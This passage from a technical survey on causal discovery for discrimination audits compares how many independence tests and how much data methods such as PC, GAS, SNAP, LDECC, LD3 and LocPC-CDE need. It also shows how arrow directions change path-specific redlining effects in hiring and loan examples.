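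In an audit, the highly connected variable is often the decision itself. Suppose a risk score depends on ten of the other 19 columns, and those 19 are unrelated to one another. PC's first 190 tests delete every edge except the ten into the score. It then tests each remaining edge with every subset of the other nine parents held fixed, which brings the total to 5,300 tests. If the score depends on all 19 columns, the total is about 5 million. After the first 190, a test deletes an edge only if its result is wrong.

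An analyst can cut the 5 million tests to about 19,000 by limiting PC to holding at most three variables fixed. But this limit can create a false finding of discrimination. If sex affects a decision only through five separate mediators, sex and the decision become independent only when all five are fixed. PC with a limit of three would leave an edge between them.

PC can also miss small separating sets. *Revisiting Causal Discovery from a Complexity-Theoretic Perspective* (Ganian, Korchemna and Szeider, 2024) constructs graphs in which holding three variables fixed is enough to separate any pair without an edge. For some pairs, PC finds only sets that grow in proportion to the number of variables, so it may need exponential time. It misses the small set because it searches only among the pair's current neighbours, and the small set includes variables that are not neighbours. This corrects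 a claim by Claassen and colleagues that PC finds the smallest separating sets, but it does not affect their result for graphs with a fixed maximum degree.

### A better limit on the number of tests

*On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) improves on PC's limit with an algorithm called Greedy Ancestral Search (GAS). The limit on its number of tests is N raised to a power proportional to s, the size of the largest group of variables in the CPDAG that all share undirected edges with one another. In the risk-score example, every edge has a direction, so s is only 1, although the score has 19 neighbours.

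GAS saves tests by working out early which variables come first. If two variables are independent overall but dependent once the score is fixed, the score must be a collider or a descendant of one, so GAS places it after them. Once the whole order is known, one test per pair is enough, so twenty variables need only 190 tests. To check for an arrow from A to a later variable B, the algorithm holds fixed everything else that comes before B. An auditor who already knows the full time order can run these tests without GAS.

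Franquesa Monés and colleagues also proved that any algorithm that relies only on such tests, with no prior knowledge, needs at least 2^s − s − 1 of them, which is 1,013 for s = 10 and more than a million for s = 20. Their work extends the 2013 result to many graphs with highly connected variables, as long as there are no hidden common causes. The 2004 hardness result still holds because it concerns a different task.

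### Large tests use up the data

These limits assume that every test gives the right answer. Wadhwa and Dong (2021) point out in *On the Sample Complexity of Causal Discovery* that the guarantees rely on such an oracle, while software in practice uses statistical tests. With categorical data, holding each additional variable fixed divides the records into smaller groups.

In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants in four groups, a test at the 1% level had a 50% chance of detecting a direct gap of about 10 points between men and women. The table shows the gap needed for the same chance of detection with other numbers of groups, with applicants spread evenly across the groups.

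| Yes-or-no variables held fixed | Groups | Applicants per group | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 8 points |
| 2 | 4 | 250 | 10 points |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 15 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 | no usable test |

With ten variables fixed, only about one group in seven would contain both a man and a woman if applicants fell into the groups at random.

When the time order is known, one test per pair is enough, but that test can be worse than many small ones. For 20 yes-or-no columns, the last test holds 18 variables fixed and divides the records into 262,144 groups. For this reason, Ganian and colleagues count the work for each combination of values separately. The problem is much smaller for numerical data with linear relations, because each extra variable in a partial correlation reduces precision about as much as losing one record.

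Running many tests also makes PC more likely to drop real edges, because it keeps an edge only if every test on it finds an association. If each of ten tests had a 95% chance of finding a real association and their errors were independent, PC would keep the edge about 60% of the time. Tests on the same records tend to fail together, so the true figure is probably higher.

### How one error leads to another

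In the earlier hiring example, region affects a test score, which affects hiring (R → Q → Y). Suppose region and score have a correlation of 0.3, and so do score and hiring. The correlation between region and hiring is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With 500 applicants, a test at the 1% level would miss this association about seven times in ten.

PC would then correctly delete the edge between region and hiring, but it would record an empty separating set for them. Because the test score is not in that set, PC would treat it as a collider, R → Q ← Y, as if being hired affected an earlier test score. The other collider, D → Y ← Q, points the edge between Q and Y the opposite way. The final graph depends on how the software handles this conflict, and Meek's rules can spread the wrong direction to other edges. Specifying the time order of the variables rules out this particular mistake.

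Schubert, Claassen and Magliacane (2026), in *Local Causal Discovery for Statistically Efficient Causal Inference*, measured how errors build up in a multi-step method. The first two steps were generally more accurate than the later ones, which rely on their results.

### Dropping variables that cannot matter

An analyst who wants only a few effects can leave some variables out of the search. *SNAP* (Sequential Non-Ancestor Pruning; Schubert, Claassen and Magliacane, 2025) removes variables that cannot be ancestors of the chosen targets, meaning those with no possible directed path to a target. It starts like PC, testing every pair with nothing held fixed, and then directs any colliders it finds. It removes non-ancestors before it runs tests that hold variables fixed, and again after every round, so the larger and less reliable tests involve fewer variables.

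Suppose the employer also records car ownership and parking permits, and gives permits only to successful applicants with cars. Car ownership and hiring are independent, but both are associated with permits, so SNAP directs both edges into the permit column. If the targets are sex and hiring, neither permits nor car ownership can affect either target, so SNAP drops both columns after the first round and keeps department, test score and region.

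With perfect tests, SNAP returns the same edges and directions among the remaining variables as a search over all of them. Its worst case is the same as PC's, because every variable might be an ancestor of a target. This situation is common in audits, where the analyst has often already removed columns that postdate the decision, and most of the remaining columns may affect it.

Schubert and colleagues tested SNAP on MAGIC-NIAB, a genetics network with 44 variables, using 1,000 simulated records and four targets. MARVEL is another method for reducing the number of tests, and FGES is a faster version of GES.

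| Method | Tests | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 12,807 | 79.3 |
| PC after one round of SNAP | 955 | 0.5 |
| MARVEL | 8,873 | 27.3 |
| SNAP alone | 955 | 0.6 |
| FGES | – | 0.7 |

Since 44 variables form 946 pairs, SNAP had almost nothing left to test after the first round. Across the experiments, its effect estimates were about as accurate as the other methods', but its graphs were slightly worse, mostly because it wrongly dropped some possible ancestors.

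### At what size the cost matters

In that experiment, PC took about 6 milliseconds per test. At that speed, the limit of 187,720 tests for 20 variables would take about 19 minutes, and the 5 million tests for a score with 19 parents would take eight to nine hours. Tests with many variables fixed may be slower. So PC is usually fast enough for an audit with 10 to 30 columns, unless the decision has many parents.

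The type of test can affect running time more than the number of variables does. Kernel tests, which can detect non-linear relations, are slow because they compare every record with every other, so Schubert and colleagues used them in the SNAP experiments only on graphs with 5 to 20 variables. In their work on background knowledge, Schubert and colleagues note that methods that accept prior knowledge as logical rules handle only tens of variables. Claassen and colleagues mention exact searches on up to 60 variables, but only for sufficiently sparse graphs.

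Beyond this size, the number of connections matters as much as the number of variables. In simulations by Franquesa Monés and colleagues with 50 variables, PC was accurate on sparse graphs but much less accurate on dense ones. GAS was the most accurate method on dense graphs but was less accurate on sparse ones. On simulated data for 100 genes, some of them highly connected, PC and FCI took too long to run. In the 2026 experiments by Schubert and colleagues on much sparser graphs, MARVEL could not handle more than 400 variables.

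A faster method can make mistakes that a slower one avoids. Franquesa Monés and colleagues also used real measurements of aircraft wing noise with six variables, which allow only 240 different tests. GAS ran 46 tests and PC ran 104, but only PC correctly found that the wing's angle, which the experimenters had set, had no causes among the other variables. GAS relied on an association that appeared when the angle was fixed, but a hidden common cause could have produced that association.

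Yes-or-no data, which are common in fairness work, are particularly hard to work with. Schubert and colleagues simulated such data from Andes, a test network with 223 variables, and looked for the adjustment set that gives the most precise estimate of an effect. PC ran about 69,000 tests and SNAP about 25,000, but neither recovered any part of the right set. An audit with 15 columns is a much smaller problem, but its tests also lose power as they divide the records into smaller groups. Merging rare categories leaves more people in each group, but it can also add false edges, as coarse income records did earlier.

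## Finding only the parents of the decision

An auditor who only wants the direct effect of X can avoid much of this work. The structural direct criterion and the controlled direct effect depend on the parents of Y, and local discovery searches for those parents without learning the causal structure among all the other variables. Some local methods return an unsorted neighbourhood, some add arrows to it, and some label each variable by its relation to X and Y.

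### Markov blanket learners

The oldest local methods find the Markov blanket of a target variable, which consists of its parents, its children and the children's other parents. IAMB, a common one, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the variable most strongly associated with the target given the current set. When no remaining variable has such an association, IAMB removes any member that is independent of the target given the others.

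In the hiring example, with hiring (Y) as the target, IAMB adds department and test score and then stops, because sex and region add no information about hiring once those two are fixed. If the data also include car ownership and parking permits, and permits go only to successful applicants with cars, the blanket has four members: department, test score, permit and car ownership. Gupta, Childers and Lipton (2023), in *Local Causal Discovery for Estimating Causal Effects*, cite a 2010 review of such methods by Aliferis and colleagues and note that the methods do not distinguish parents from children. An auditor who held permits fixed would find no difference in hiring between men and women with permits, even if the employer had discriminated, because every permit holder was hired.

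The problem disappears if the auditor drops every column that postdates the decision. If the data include all the parents of Y, its Markov blanket is then just those parents, and X is in the blanket exactly when the structural direct criterion is 1. A Markov blanket learner and a reliable time order are therefore enough for many audits. The methods below help when the time order is uncertain, or when the auditor wants to run fewer tests or learn more about each variable.

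### Adding directions: MB-by-MB and LDECC

MB-by-MB learns the Markov blanket of the target, then the blankets of its neighbours, and so on outwards. After each step it looks for colliders in the part of the graph it has learned and applies Meek's rules. It stops when every edge at the target has a direction, or when it cannot direct any more of them.

In the earlier example, race and age both affect prior offences (M), which affect a risk score (Y). Suppose the auditor does not know whether the offences or the score came first. MB-by-MB finds that M is the only neighbour of Y. It then learns the edges around M and finds the collider race → M ← age. Meek's first rule directs the remaining edge as M → Y.

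Local discovery using eager collider checks (LDECC), which Gupta and colleagues introduced, reaches the same answer without working out the edges around M. Whenever it finds that two variables are independent given some set, it adds the target to that set and tests the two variables again. If they are now dependent, the target must be a collider between them or a descendant of one. The smallest set of the target's neighbours that separates it from either variable then contains only parents. Here race and age are independent overall but dependent among people with the same score. M separates the score from both, so M is a parent of the score.

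Either method can be much faster than the other. If a densely connected group of variables lies between the target and the nearest useful collider, MB-by-MB has to work through the group, while LDECC can skip it. But LDECC runs its tests in the same order as PC, over the whole dataset, so a densely connected group far from the target can slow it down when the collider it needs has a large separating set. Gupta and colleagues suggest running both at once and stopping when one finishes, which takes at most twice as many tests as the faster method alone.

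LDECC was designed to estimate total effects, so the target in its experiments was the cause, not the outcome. The experiments used 250 random graphs with 20 covariates and three mediators. In about 77% of these graphs, perfect tests could determine the direction of every edge connected to the cause. In the others, the methods return a set of possible effects, one for each set of parents that fits the data. LDECC and MB-by-MB ran similar numbers of tests, but LDECC's effect estimates had much smaller errors. On the 44-variable genetics network from the previous section, PC needed about 1.47 million tests when every test result was correct. It needed only about 13,000 with 1,000 simulated records, probably because tests on limited data miss weak associations, which leads PC to delete edges early.

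A protected attribute with no causes has no parents to find, so an auditor would usually apply these methods to Y instead. Prior knowledge can help in that case too. Schubert and colleagues adapted LDECC to skip tests for edges that the analyst already knows exist. Knowing the direction of one edge can also reveal the direction of others. If the analyst tells LDECC that race affects prior offences, and race and the score are independent only when prior offences are held fixed, then the score must be an effect of prior offences. An analyst who added the known arrow only after the search could miss this effect, because LDECC does not use Meek's rules to infer further directions from known ones.

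### Sorting variables by their relation to X and Y

*Local Discovery by Partitioning* (Maasch, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced LDP, which labels each covariate (any recorded variable other than X and Y) by how it is connected to X and Y, without drawing a graph. Every covariate in any causal graph belongs to exactly one of eight groups. The examples below are about sex and hiring unless the table names another attribute.

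| Group | Relation to X and Y | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Causes of both X and Y | Place of birth, if X is religion |
| Colliders | Affected by X, and also by Y or a cause of Y | A prize for women with high test scores |
| Mediators | On a directed path from X to Y | Department |
| Other causes of Y | Independent of X until Y is fixed | Test score, region |
| Instruments | Affect Y only through X | Parents' religion, if X is religion and there is no other route |
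| Effects of Y | Connected to X only through Y | Staff badge |
| Effects of X alone | Connected to Y only through X | "Ms" or "Mr" on the application form |
| Irrelevant variables | Not connected to X or Y | Day of the week the application arrived |

Some groups also include proxies, such as a variable that a confounder affects but that has no effect of its own on Y.

LDP uses the confounders as an adjustment set for the total effect. The number of tests it runs grows at most with the square of the number of covariates, and most tests hold only one or two variables fixed. On a benchmark with 33 variables, Maasch and colleagues found that LDP was 1,400 to 2,500 times faster than PC.

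LDP's guarantee requires the data to include at least one instrument and at least one other cause of Y. The instrument can also be used to check for hidden confounding. Suppose the instrument is parents' religion, which affects a loan decision only through the applicant's own religion. If an unrecorded confounder affected both the applicant's religion and the decision, the applicant's religion would be a collider, a common effect of that confounder and parents' religion. Fixing the applicant's religion would then make parents' religion and the decision dependent. Maasch and colleagues prove that if the two are independent once the applicant's religion and the confounders LDP found are fixed, those confounders block every non-causal path between the applicant's religion and the decision.

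This is useful for religion or disability, which have causes that an auditor might record. It is less useful for sex at birth, because nothing in a typical dataset could serve as an instrument. But if sex has no causes and selection does not distort the sample, there is no confounding to remove.

Schubert and colleagues developed LOAD, a newer local method for total effects. It first checks whether the data determine the effect. If they do, LOAD looks for the adjustment set that gives the most precise estimate. If they don't, it returns every set of possible parents of X that fits the data.

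### LD3: testing whether X is a parent of Y

LD3, short for local discovery for direct discrimination, uses the same eight groups to answer a narrower question. Maasch and colleagues designed it to find the parents of Y and decide whether X is one of them. Besides the causal Markov and faithfulness assumptions, it makes two assumptions about the data:

- Y has no descendants among the recorded variables.
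- Every parent of Y is in the data.

The auditor can usually satisfy the first condition by dropping columns recorded after Y. Doing so leaves no effects of Y in the data, so any remaining collider comes from X and a cause of Y.

The second condition is weaker than causal sufficiency because it allows hidden causes elsewhere in the graph. It would still hold if an unrecorded trait such as ambition affected both the department people choose and their test scores, as long as ambition did not affect hiring directly. In simulations where the true direct effect was 1.25, hiding variables that were not adjacent to Y left the estimate at 1.25. The condition is hard to meet when people make the decision, because an interviewer may respond to things that nobody writes down. It is more believable when software computes Y from a list of inputs that the auditor has seen.

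LD3 then works as follows:

1. Set aside every covariate that is independent of both X and Y.
2. Set aside every covariate that is associated with Y but becomes independent of Y once X is fixed.
3. Put on a separate list every covariate that is independent of X but becomes dependent on X once Y is fixed. These are the other causes of Y.
4. Test each remaining covariate against Y while holding fixed X, the separate list and all the other remaining covariates. If it is still associated with Y, keep it as a parent.
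5. Test each covariate on the separate list against Y while holding fixed X, the parents from step 4 and the rest of the list. If it is still associated with Y, keep it as a parent.
6. Return all the parents from steps 4 and 5.
7. Test X against Y while holding fixed the parents from step 4. If they are still associated, report that X is a parent of Y.

Steps 1 and 2 cannot remove a parent, because a parent stays associated with Y no matter which other variables are held fixed. So by step 4, the variables held fixed include every other parent of Y. A covariate that is not a parent then has no open path to Y and fails the test. This is how LD3 removes colliders such as the prize for women with high scores.

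In the hiring example, the covariates are department, test score and region:

| Question | Department | Test score | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of both sex and hiring? | No | No | No |
| Independent of hiring once sex is fixed? | No | No | No |
| Independent of sex, but dependent once hiring is fixed? | No | Yes, goes on the list | Yes, goes on the list |
| Still associated with hiring in step 4? | Yes, kept | – | – |
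| Still associated with hiring in step 5? | – | Yes, kept | No, dropped |

LD3 adds test score and region to the list because hiring is a collider. Among successful applicants, those who applied to a strict department tend to have higher scores. Men and women apply to different departments, so in this group sex is related to both score and region. Step 5 removes region because it affects hiring only through the test score. LD3 returns department and test score, then finds that sex and hiring are independent once department is fixed, so sex is not a parent of hiring.

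LD3 reaches the opposite result in the earlier loan example. Postal code and income are both associated with race, so LD3 sets neither aside, and it keeps both in step 4. Race and the loan are still associated when postal code and income are held fixed, so LD3 reports a direct effect of race on the loan. It does not report that postal code affects income.

### A weakness in the final test

Step 7 holds fixed only the parents from step 4, which makes the test more sensitive when records are few. But this set can be too small. Suppose again that unrecorded ambition affects both department and test score, and that the employer ignores sex. This case meets both of LD3's conditions. Department is a collider between sex and ambition, so fixing it opens the path sex → department ← ambition → test score → hiring. Fixing the test score too would block this path, but LD3 leaves it out of the final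 test because it came from the separate list. With enough records, LD3 would therefore wrongly report direct discrimination.

The same thing happens if applicants see their test scores before choosing a department. In both cases, the simple remedy is to hold fixed every parent that LD3 returned. Sex and hiring are then independent, as they should be. These two cases contradict the claim by Maasch and colleagues that the final test is always correct with unlimited data, but they do not affect the result about finding the parents.

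### How many tests LD3 needs

Steps 1 to 3 use at most four different tests for each covariate: against X, against Y, against Y with X fixed, and against X with Y fixed. Each covariate then needs at most one more test, in step 4 or step 5. Adding the final test of X against Y gives at most 5k + 1 tests for k covariates, or 91 tests for 18 covariates.

In the hiring example, LD3 runs 15 of a possible 16 tests, because department is associated with sex and LD3 does not need to test that pair again with hiring fixed. In an analysis of liver transplants with 16 covariates, LD3 ran 71 to 75 tests, against a limit of 81.

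### Why the parents are enough for the weighted controlled direct effect

To estimate the direct effect of X on Y, an adjustment set must block every path from X to Y except the direct arrow, as well as the non-causal paths between the mediators and Y. Since Y has no recorded descendants in the set, an unwanted association can reach Y only through one of its parents, and holding that parent fixed blocks the path.

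Fixing a parent can open a path on which it is a collider, as fixing department did above. But such a path must enter Y through another parent, which is also fixed. Fixing both department and test score therefore blocks every path from sex to hiring, even when ambition is unrecorded.

However, LD3 doesn't distinguish confounders from mediators, and the formula for the weighted effect gives them separate weights. The distinction doesn't matter if the direct gap is the same for every combination of the parents' values. If the gap varies, the auditor also has to decide which parents are mediators, and knowing the time order is often enough to do so.

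### The cost of adjusting for everything

When LD3's two assumptions hold, the full set of covariates is also a valid adjustment set, so an auditor could skip discovery. But adjusting for some covariates makes the estimate less precise. For example, the title on an application form nearly determines the applicant's sex, so adjusting for it leaves few men and women with the same title to compare.

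Maasch and colleagues measured how much adjusting for extra covariates increases variance, using a simulated graph with 15 covariates, of which only three were parents of Y. In a linear version with a true direct effect of 7, estimates that adjusted for all 15 had 7.8 to 9.6 times the variance of estimates that adjusted only for the parents. Neither variance fell as the number of records rose from 100 to 10,000, although sampling variance should have shrunk about a hundredfold. Something other than sampling error must have caused much of the variation, so these ratios may not apply to real audits.

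They also simulated categorical variables with non-linear effects and used a flexible machine-learning estimator. Each row of the table covers 100 simulated datasets.

| Records | Mean, all covariates | Variance, all covariates | Mean, parents LD3 found | Variance, parents LD3 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.239 | 0.052 | 0.344 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | −0.011 | 0.038 | 0.349 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.151 | 0.013 | 0.344 | 0.000 |

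Adjusting for the true parents gave almost the same results as adjusting for those that LD3 found. Adjusting for everything is valid in theory, but in practice it biased this estimator as well as adding noise. At 1,000 records, the average of 100 estimates was 0.36 lower than with the parents alone. Noise can't explain a gap that large, because with a variance of 0.038 the average should be within about 0.04 of the true value. The bias probably arose because the extra covariates predict X so well that little variation in X is left for estimating its effect.

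A short list of parents is also easier to act on, because an auditor can ask a lender to justify five inputs but not hundreds. In Andes, the test network with 223 variables, LD3 used 50,000 records and reduced 221 covariates to an average of 4.5 in under a second. It missed about 9% of the true parents.

### LD3 against other methods

Maasch and colleagues first ran LD3 on 90 random graphs with 5 to 500 variables, using perfect answers to every independence test. It found every parent of Y and added no false ones. This confirms the logic of steps 1 to 6 but doesn't show how well the method works on real records. The scores covered only the parents that LD3 returned, so they would not have revealed the problem with step 7.

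They then used SANGIOVESE, a published model of how growing conditions affect Tuscan grapes, to simulate ten datasets at each of three sizes. The table shows what share of grape weight's true parents each method found.

| Method | 250 records | 500 records | 1,000 records | Tests at 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD3 | 55% | 74% | 95% | 61 |
| LDP, keeping only parents | 64% | 66% | 92% | 75 |
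| NOTEARS | 70% | 66% | 65% | – |
| DirectLiNGAM | 48% | 41% | 54% | – |
| MB-by-MB | 35% | 39% | 46% | 593 |
| LDECC | 32% | 45% | 41% | 669 |
| PC | 36% | 32% | 21% | 1,334 |

LD3 returned no false parents at any sample size. With 250 records, though, it missed almost half of the true parents, and both LDP and NOTEARS had higher F1 scores.

The comparison is also unfair to PC, LDECC and MB-by-MB. LD3 assumes that Y comes last, so it can treat every neighbour of Y as a parent. The other three had to infer the directions from the data, and the scoring did not count a neighbour as a parent if its edge stayed undirected. On another benchmark, a network of 11 proteins, PC and LDECC with perfect tests scored zero when only directed edges counted, and 100% when undirected neighbours of Y counted too. An auditor who tells PC that the decision came last would get the second result.

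LD3's advantage in the number of tests is more convincing. It needed 37 tests on the protein network, while PC needed 740 and LDECC about 650. But even this advantage did not hold on Asia, a small medical benchmark, where LDECC needed 25 tests and LD3 needed 29 to 31.

### LocPC-CDE: growing outward from the decision

LocPC-CDE suits data in which Y may have descendants. Loranchet and Assaad designed it to check whether the data determine the controlled direct effect (CDE) of X on Y and, if so, to return the parents of Y. Unlike LD3, it assumes no hidden common causes. It needs faithfulness only for the tests it runs around Y.

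Emily Flanagan showed in a 2020 thesis that an equivalence class determines the controlled direct effect if and only if every edge at Y has a direction, and the method uses this result. If an edge M – Y is undirected, M is a parent of Y in some graphs in the class and an effect of Y in others. The auditor should hold M fixed only if it is a parent.

LocPC-CDE starts by joining Y to every other variable. It then deletes edges as PC does, but it tests only pairs that include Y and holds fixed only the remaining neighbours of Y. If this deletes the edge between X and Y, the effect is zero and the search ends. In the hiring example, sex and hiring are independent once department is fixed, so the method stops without examining the rest of the graph.

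If X is still a neighbour, LocPC-CDE repeats the tests around each neighbour of Y, directs any colliders and applies Meek's rules. It then moves one step further out, to the neighbours' neighbours, and continues until every edge at Y has a direction. Suppose the employer does prefer men, so that sex also has an arrow into hiring. After one step outward, the method finds that test score is independent of both sex and department. This gives the colliders sex → hiring ← test score and department → hiring ← test score. All three edges now point into hiring, so the search ends without finding where region belongs in the graph.

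Sometimes the direction of an edge at Y cannot be determined, however long the search continues. LocPC-CDE therefore looks for a group of explored variables, including Y, whose edges cannot be given new directions by anything found outside the group. Information about direction spreads only along edges, so a group with no edges to outside variables always meets this condition.

Suppose the employer recorded only sex, department and hiring, along with 40 columns unrelated to any of them. If the employer prefers men, an edge joins each pair of sex, department and hiring. This leaves no unshielded colliders, so every edge stays undirected, and no edges connect these three variables to the other columns. LocPC-CDE returns that the records do not determine the effect, without testing the 40 columns against one another.

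The full rule allows some edges to lead out of the group. LocPC-CDE marks an edge from an explored variable V to an outside variable W if W is not needed to separate V from anything further out. If the search later finds more variables beyond W, W must be a collider between them and V, so the edge will point from V to W. An outward arrow cannot determine the direction of any edge inside the group. But two marked edges at the same variable could form a collider there, with both arrows pointing into the group. The method therefore stops only if no unmarked, undirected edge leads out of the group and no member has more than one marked edge leading out. Loranchet and Assaad prove that the method could not have reached the same conclusion at an earlier step.

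This conclusion applies only when the auditor relies on the records alone. An auditor who knows that hiring came after sex and department can direct both edges immediately, and the software accepts such knowledge as input. Loranchet and Assaad also prove that any false neighbour of Y left after the first stage must be a descendant of Y. If the decision comes last, it has no descendants, so the first stage alone finds exactly its parents.

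### Experiments with LocPC-CDE

Loranchet and Assaad compared the method with PC, LDECC, MB-by-MB and CMB, another method that starts from Markov blankets. They simulated 5,000 records from each of a set of random graphs with 10 to 200 variables. The data were either numerical, with linear effects, or binary. For each graph size and data type, they generated 100 graphs in which the class determines the effect and 100 in which it does not.

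LocPC-CDE almost always needed the fewest tests, and its advantage held as the graphs grew. LDECC was occasionally slightly better on small linear graphs. On binary data, CMB and MB-by-MB sometimes ran more tests than PC needed to learn the whole graph.

When the class determined the effect, most methods nearly always recognised this, although LDECC got worse on large linear graphs. LocPC-CDE and PC recovered the parents about equally well on linear data, so local search saved work but did not improve accuracy. When the class did not determine the effect, every method recognised this in fewer than half of the graphs.

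Loranchet and Assaad also searched for the parents of diabetes in French health records from 101 administrative departments. LocPC-CDE and PC both returned chronic kidney disease and vascular disease as parents, but LocPC-CDE ran 170 tests and PC ran 1,613. Their agreement does not show that the arrows point the right way, because diabetes often causes both conditions. Loranchet and Assaad do not treat the result as evidence of causation.

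### When the decision has many parents

The random graphs in these experiments had only about two edges per variable. A decision may depend on most of the columns in the data, and then a PC-style search around Y saves very little. In the earlier example, a risk score had ten parents among 19 columns that were unrelated to one another. Suppose that X is one of the ten parents, that Y comes last and that every test is correct. The numbers of tests are then:

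| Method | Tests | Most variables held fixed at once |
|---|---|---|
| PC on the whole graph | 5,300 | 9 |
| First stage of LocPC-CDE | 5,129 | 9 |
| IAMB | 164 | 10 |
| LD3 | 64 | 9 |
| One test per column, with all the others fixed | 19 | 18 |

The search around Y still has to try every combination of the other nine parents for each edge it keeps, and these tests make up nearly all the tests PC runs. LD3 avoids this by testing each likely parent once, with all the other likely parents held fixed.

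LD3 does well here partly because nine columns are irrelevant and it can discard each after two tests. In many audits, nearly every column is related to both X and Y. LD3 then has little or nothing to discard, and each test in step 4 holds X and all the other covariates fixed, as in the last row of the table. With yes-or-no columns, this can leave hardly any records in each group. An auditor with a few thousand records should merge or drop columns before the search, or use a test that assumes a simple form for the effects, such as a regression without interactions.

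## Questions the parents of the decision cannot answer

Even when a local method finds exactly the right parents of the decision, a regulator may be unable to determine from them how much of a gap comes from postal codes. In the loan example, reversing one arrow that does not touch the decision changes the redlining effect, even though the data stay the same.

### One reversed arrow

The example has four variables: race (X), postal code (Z), income (I) and the loan (Y). Every pair stays associated whatever else the auditor holds fixed, so conditional independence tests delete none of the six edges. The resulting graph has no unshielded colliders, so the tests cannot direct any edge either, and all 24 orderings of the variables fit the records. Putting race first and the loan last leaves two graphs, one with Z → I and one with I → Z.

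The earlier calculations used Z → I. In the other graph, race affects income, and then race and income together affect postal code. The same records give these probabilities:

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 32% | 62% |
| Favoured postal code, if income is low | 18% | 63% |
| Favoured postal code, if income is high | 56% | 90% |

They reproduce the original shares exactly. For example, 32% of Black applicants have a high income and 56.25% of those live in a favoured postal code, so 18% of all Black applicants have both, as before.

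Race, postal code and income are the parents of the loan in both graphs. The direct effect (0.388 − 0.288 = 0.10) and the whole indirect effect (0.22) are also the same in both. The redlining effect, which covers every path through postal code, differs between the two graphs.

With Z → I, the redlining effect is 0.18, as before. Raising the share of Black applicants in favoured postal codes from 30% to 80% adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to the approval rate directly, and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 through income.

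With I → Z, the redlining paths are X → Z → Y and X → I → Z → Y, while X → I → Y is legitimate. Income is now the first step after X on both a redlining path and a legitimate one, which makes it a recanting witness. As a result, no formula recovers the effect from the records for every possible approval rule.

Suppose the auditor ignores the arrow between postal code and income and treats them as parallel routes. The calculation is then

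Σ P(z | x₁) P(i | x₀) P(y | x₀, z, i) − P(y | x₀) = 0.388 − 0.288 = 0.10.

If postal code affects income, the figure of 0.10 omits the 0.08 that passes through income. If income affects postal code, 0.10 is right, but only because postal code and income do not interact in this lender's rule. Under the earlier variant of the rule, which adds 0.2 for applicants with both a favoured postal code and a high income, the redlining effect is 0.24 if postal code affects income, and anywhere from 0.104 to 0.122 if income affects postal code.

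Another column in the data could show whether postal code affects income or income affects postal code. Suppose the records show whether each applicant's employer raised pay last year, and that pay rises are unrelated to race and affect the loan only through income. Pay rises would then be associated with postal code if income affects postal code, and independent of it otherwise. LD3 would not run this test, because it tests covariates only against X and Y, and it would drop pay rises from its results because they are not a parent of the loan.

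### Which paths count as redlining

The answer also depends on a legal judgement about paths that contain both redlining and justified mediators. Zhang and colleagues treat a path as redlining if any variable on it is a redlining variable. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) instead treats a whole path as acceptable if any variable on it is justified. Under that rule, only X → Z → Y is objectionable, whichever way the arrow between postal code and income points.

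| Paths that count as redlining | Postal code affects income | Income affects postal code |
|---|---|---|
| All paths through postal code | 0.18 | 0.10, but only without an interaction |
| Paths through postal code that avoid income | 0.10, but only without an interaction | 0.084 |

All four figures come from the same records and the same parents. Under each rule, the effect is generally computable in one graph, but there is a recanting witness in the other, so an auditor cannot avoid the problem by choosing one rule over the other.

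A redlining variable need not be a parent of the decision. Suppose the lender stops using postal code but keeps the same weight on income, and postal code affects income. LD3 would correctly leave postal code out of the parents. But the path X → Z → I → Y would carry an effect of 0.08, which Zhang and colleagues' definition counts as indirect discrimination. An auditor who looked only at the list of parents would not know to measure this effect.

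In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) divide mediators this way to audit AI models that score job applications. They built 60,800 artificial résumés for five occupations from US population statistics. They treat education and work experience as justified mediators, and name and address as redlining ones. Because the two groups of mediators may influence each other, Yu and colleagues average over the order in which the groups switch from x₀ to x₁.

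This average deals with interactions in the decision rule, but the analyst still has to know the direction of the arrow to decide which group of mediators comes first. Both halves of their formula generate the redlining variables first and then the qualifications given those variables. In the loan example, this order assigns 0.18 to postal code and 0.04 to income. The same kind of average with income generated first assigns 0.08 to postal code and 0.14 to income.

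### Confounders, mediators and permitted variables

As shown earlier, the parents alone can give the whole indirect effect if X has no causes, Y has no effects and there is no hidden confounding. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2018) prove the same for scores in *On Discrimination Discovery and Removal in Ranked Data using Causal Graph*. Under these conditions, every parent of Y that is associated with X must be a mediator.

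When X does have causes, the auditor must separate mediators from confounders, and LD3 cannot do this. If X is religion and Y is a loan, for example, place of birth may affect both, while occupation may be a mediator. Place of birth and occupation are each associated with religion and with the loan, and each remains associated with the loan when LD3 holds everything else fixed, so they give the same result on every test LD3 runs. They differ in the direction of their edges with religion, which do not involve the loan.

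Maasch and colleagues say this limitation rules out analysing indirect and spurious discrimination, and they suggest natural and path-specific effects for future work. The resulting error can be large, since treating postal code as a confounder instead of a mediator cuts the calculated total effect of race on loans from 0.32 to 0.14, as shown earlier.

Separating mediators from confounders is still not enough if the law permits only some of the variables in each group. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with an imagined court case about the COMPAS risk score. Their analysis attributes 5.7 percentage points of the racial gap to mediators and 4.0 points to confounders. The judge then rules that the score may use age, prior offences and the degree of the charge, but not gender or juvenile offences. Age and gender are confounders and the other three variables are mediators, so the ruling permits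 some variables in each group and forbids others.

To divide the 5.7 points, Plečko and Bareinboim switch the mediators from one racial group's values to the other's in causal order. The 4.0 points need a similar procedure. For confounders C₁ and C₂, with C₁ first, the part of P(y | x) due to confounding is the sum of two terms:

- C₁'s part: Σ P(y | x, c₁, c₂) [P(c₁, c₂ | x) − P(c₁) P(c₂ | c₁, x)]
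- C₂'s part: Σ P(y | x, c₁, c₂) [P(c₁) P(c₂ | c₁, x) − P(c₁, c₂)]

The first term removes the association between X and C₁, and the second removes the remaining association through C₂. A list of the risk score's parents doesn't show which variables belong in each group or how the groups are ordered. Plečko and Bareinboim's structural test for unjustified indirect effects starts from the children of X rather than the parents of Y, and checks whether X has a child that can affect Y and that the decision-maker may not legally use.

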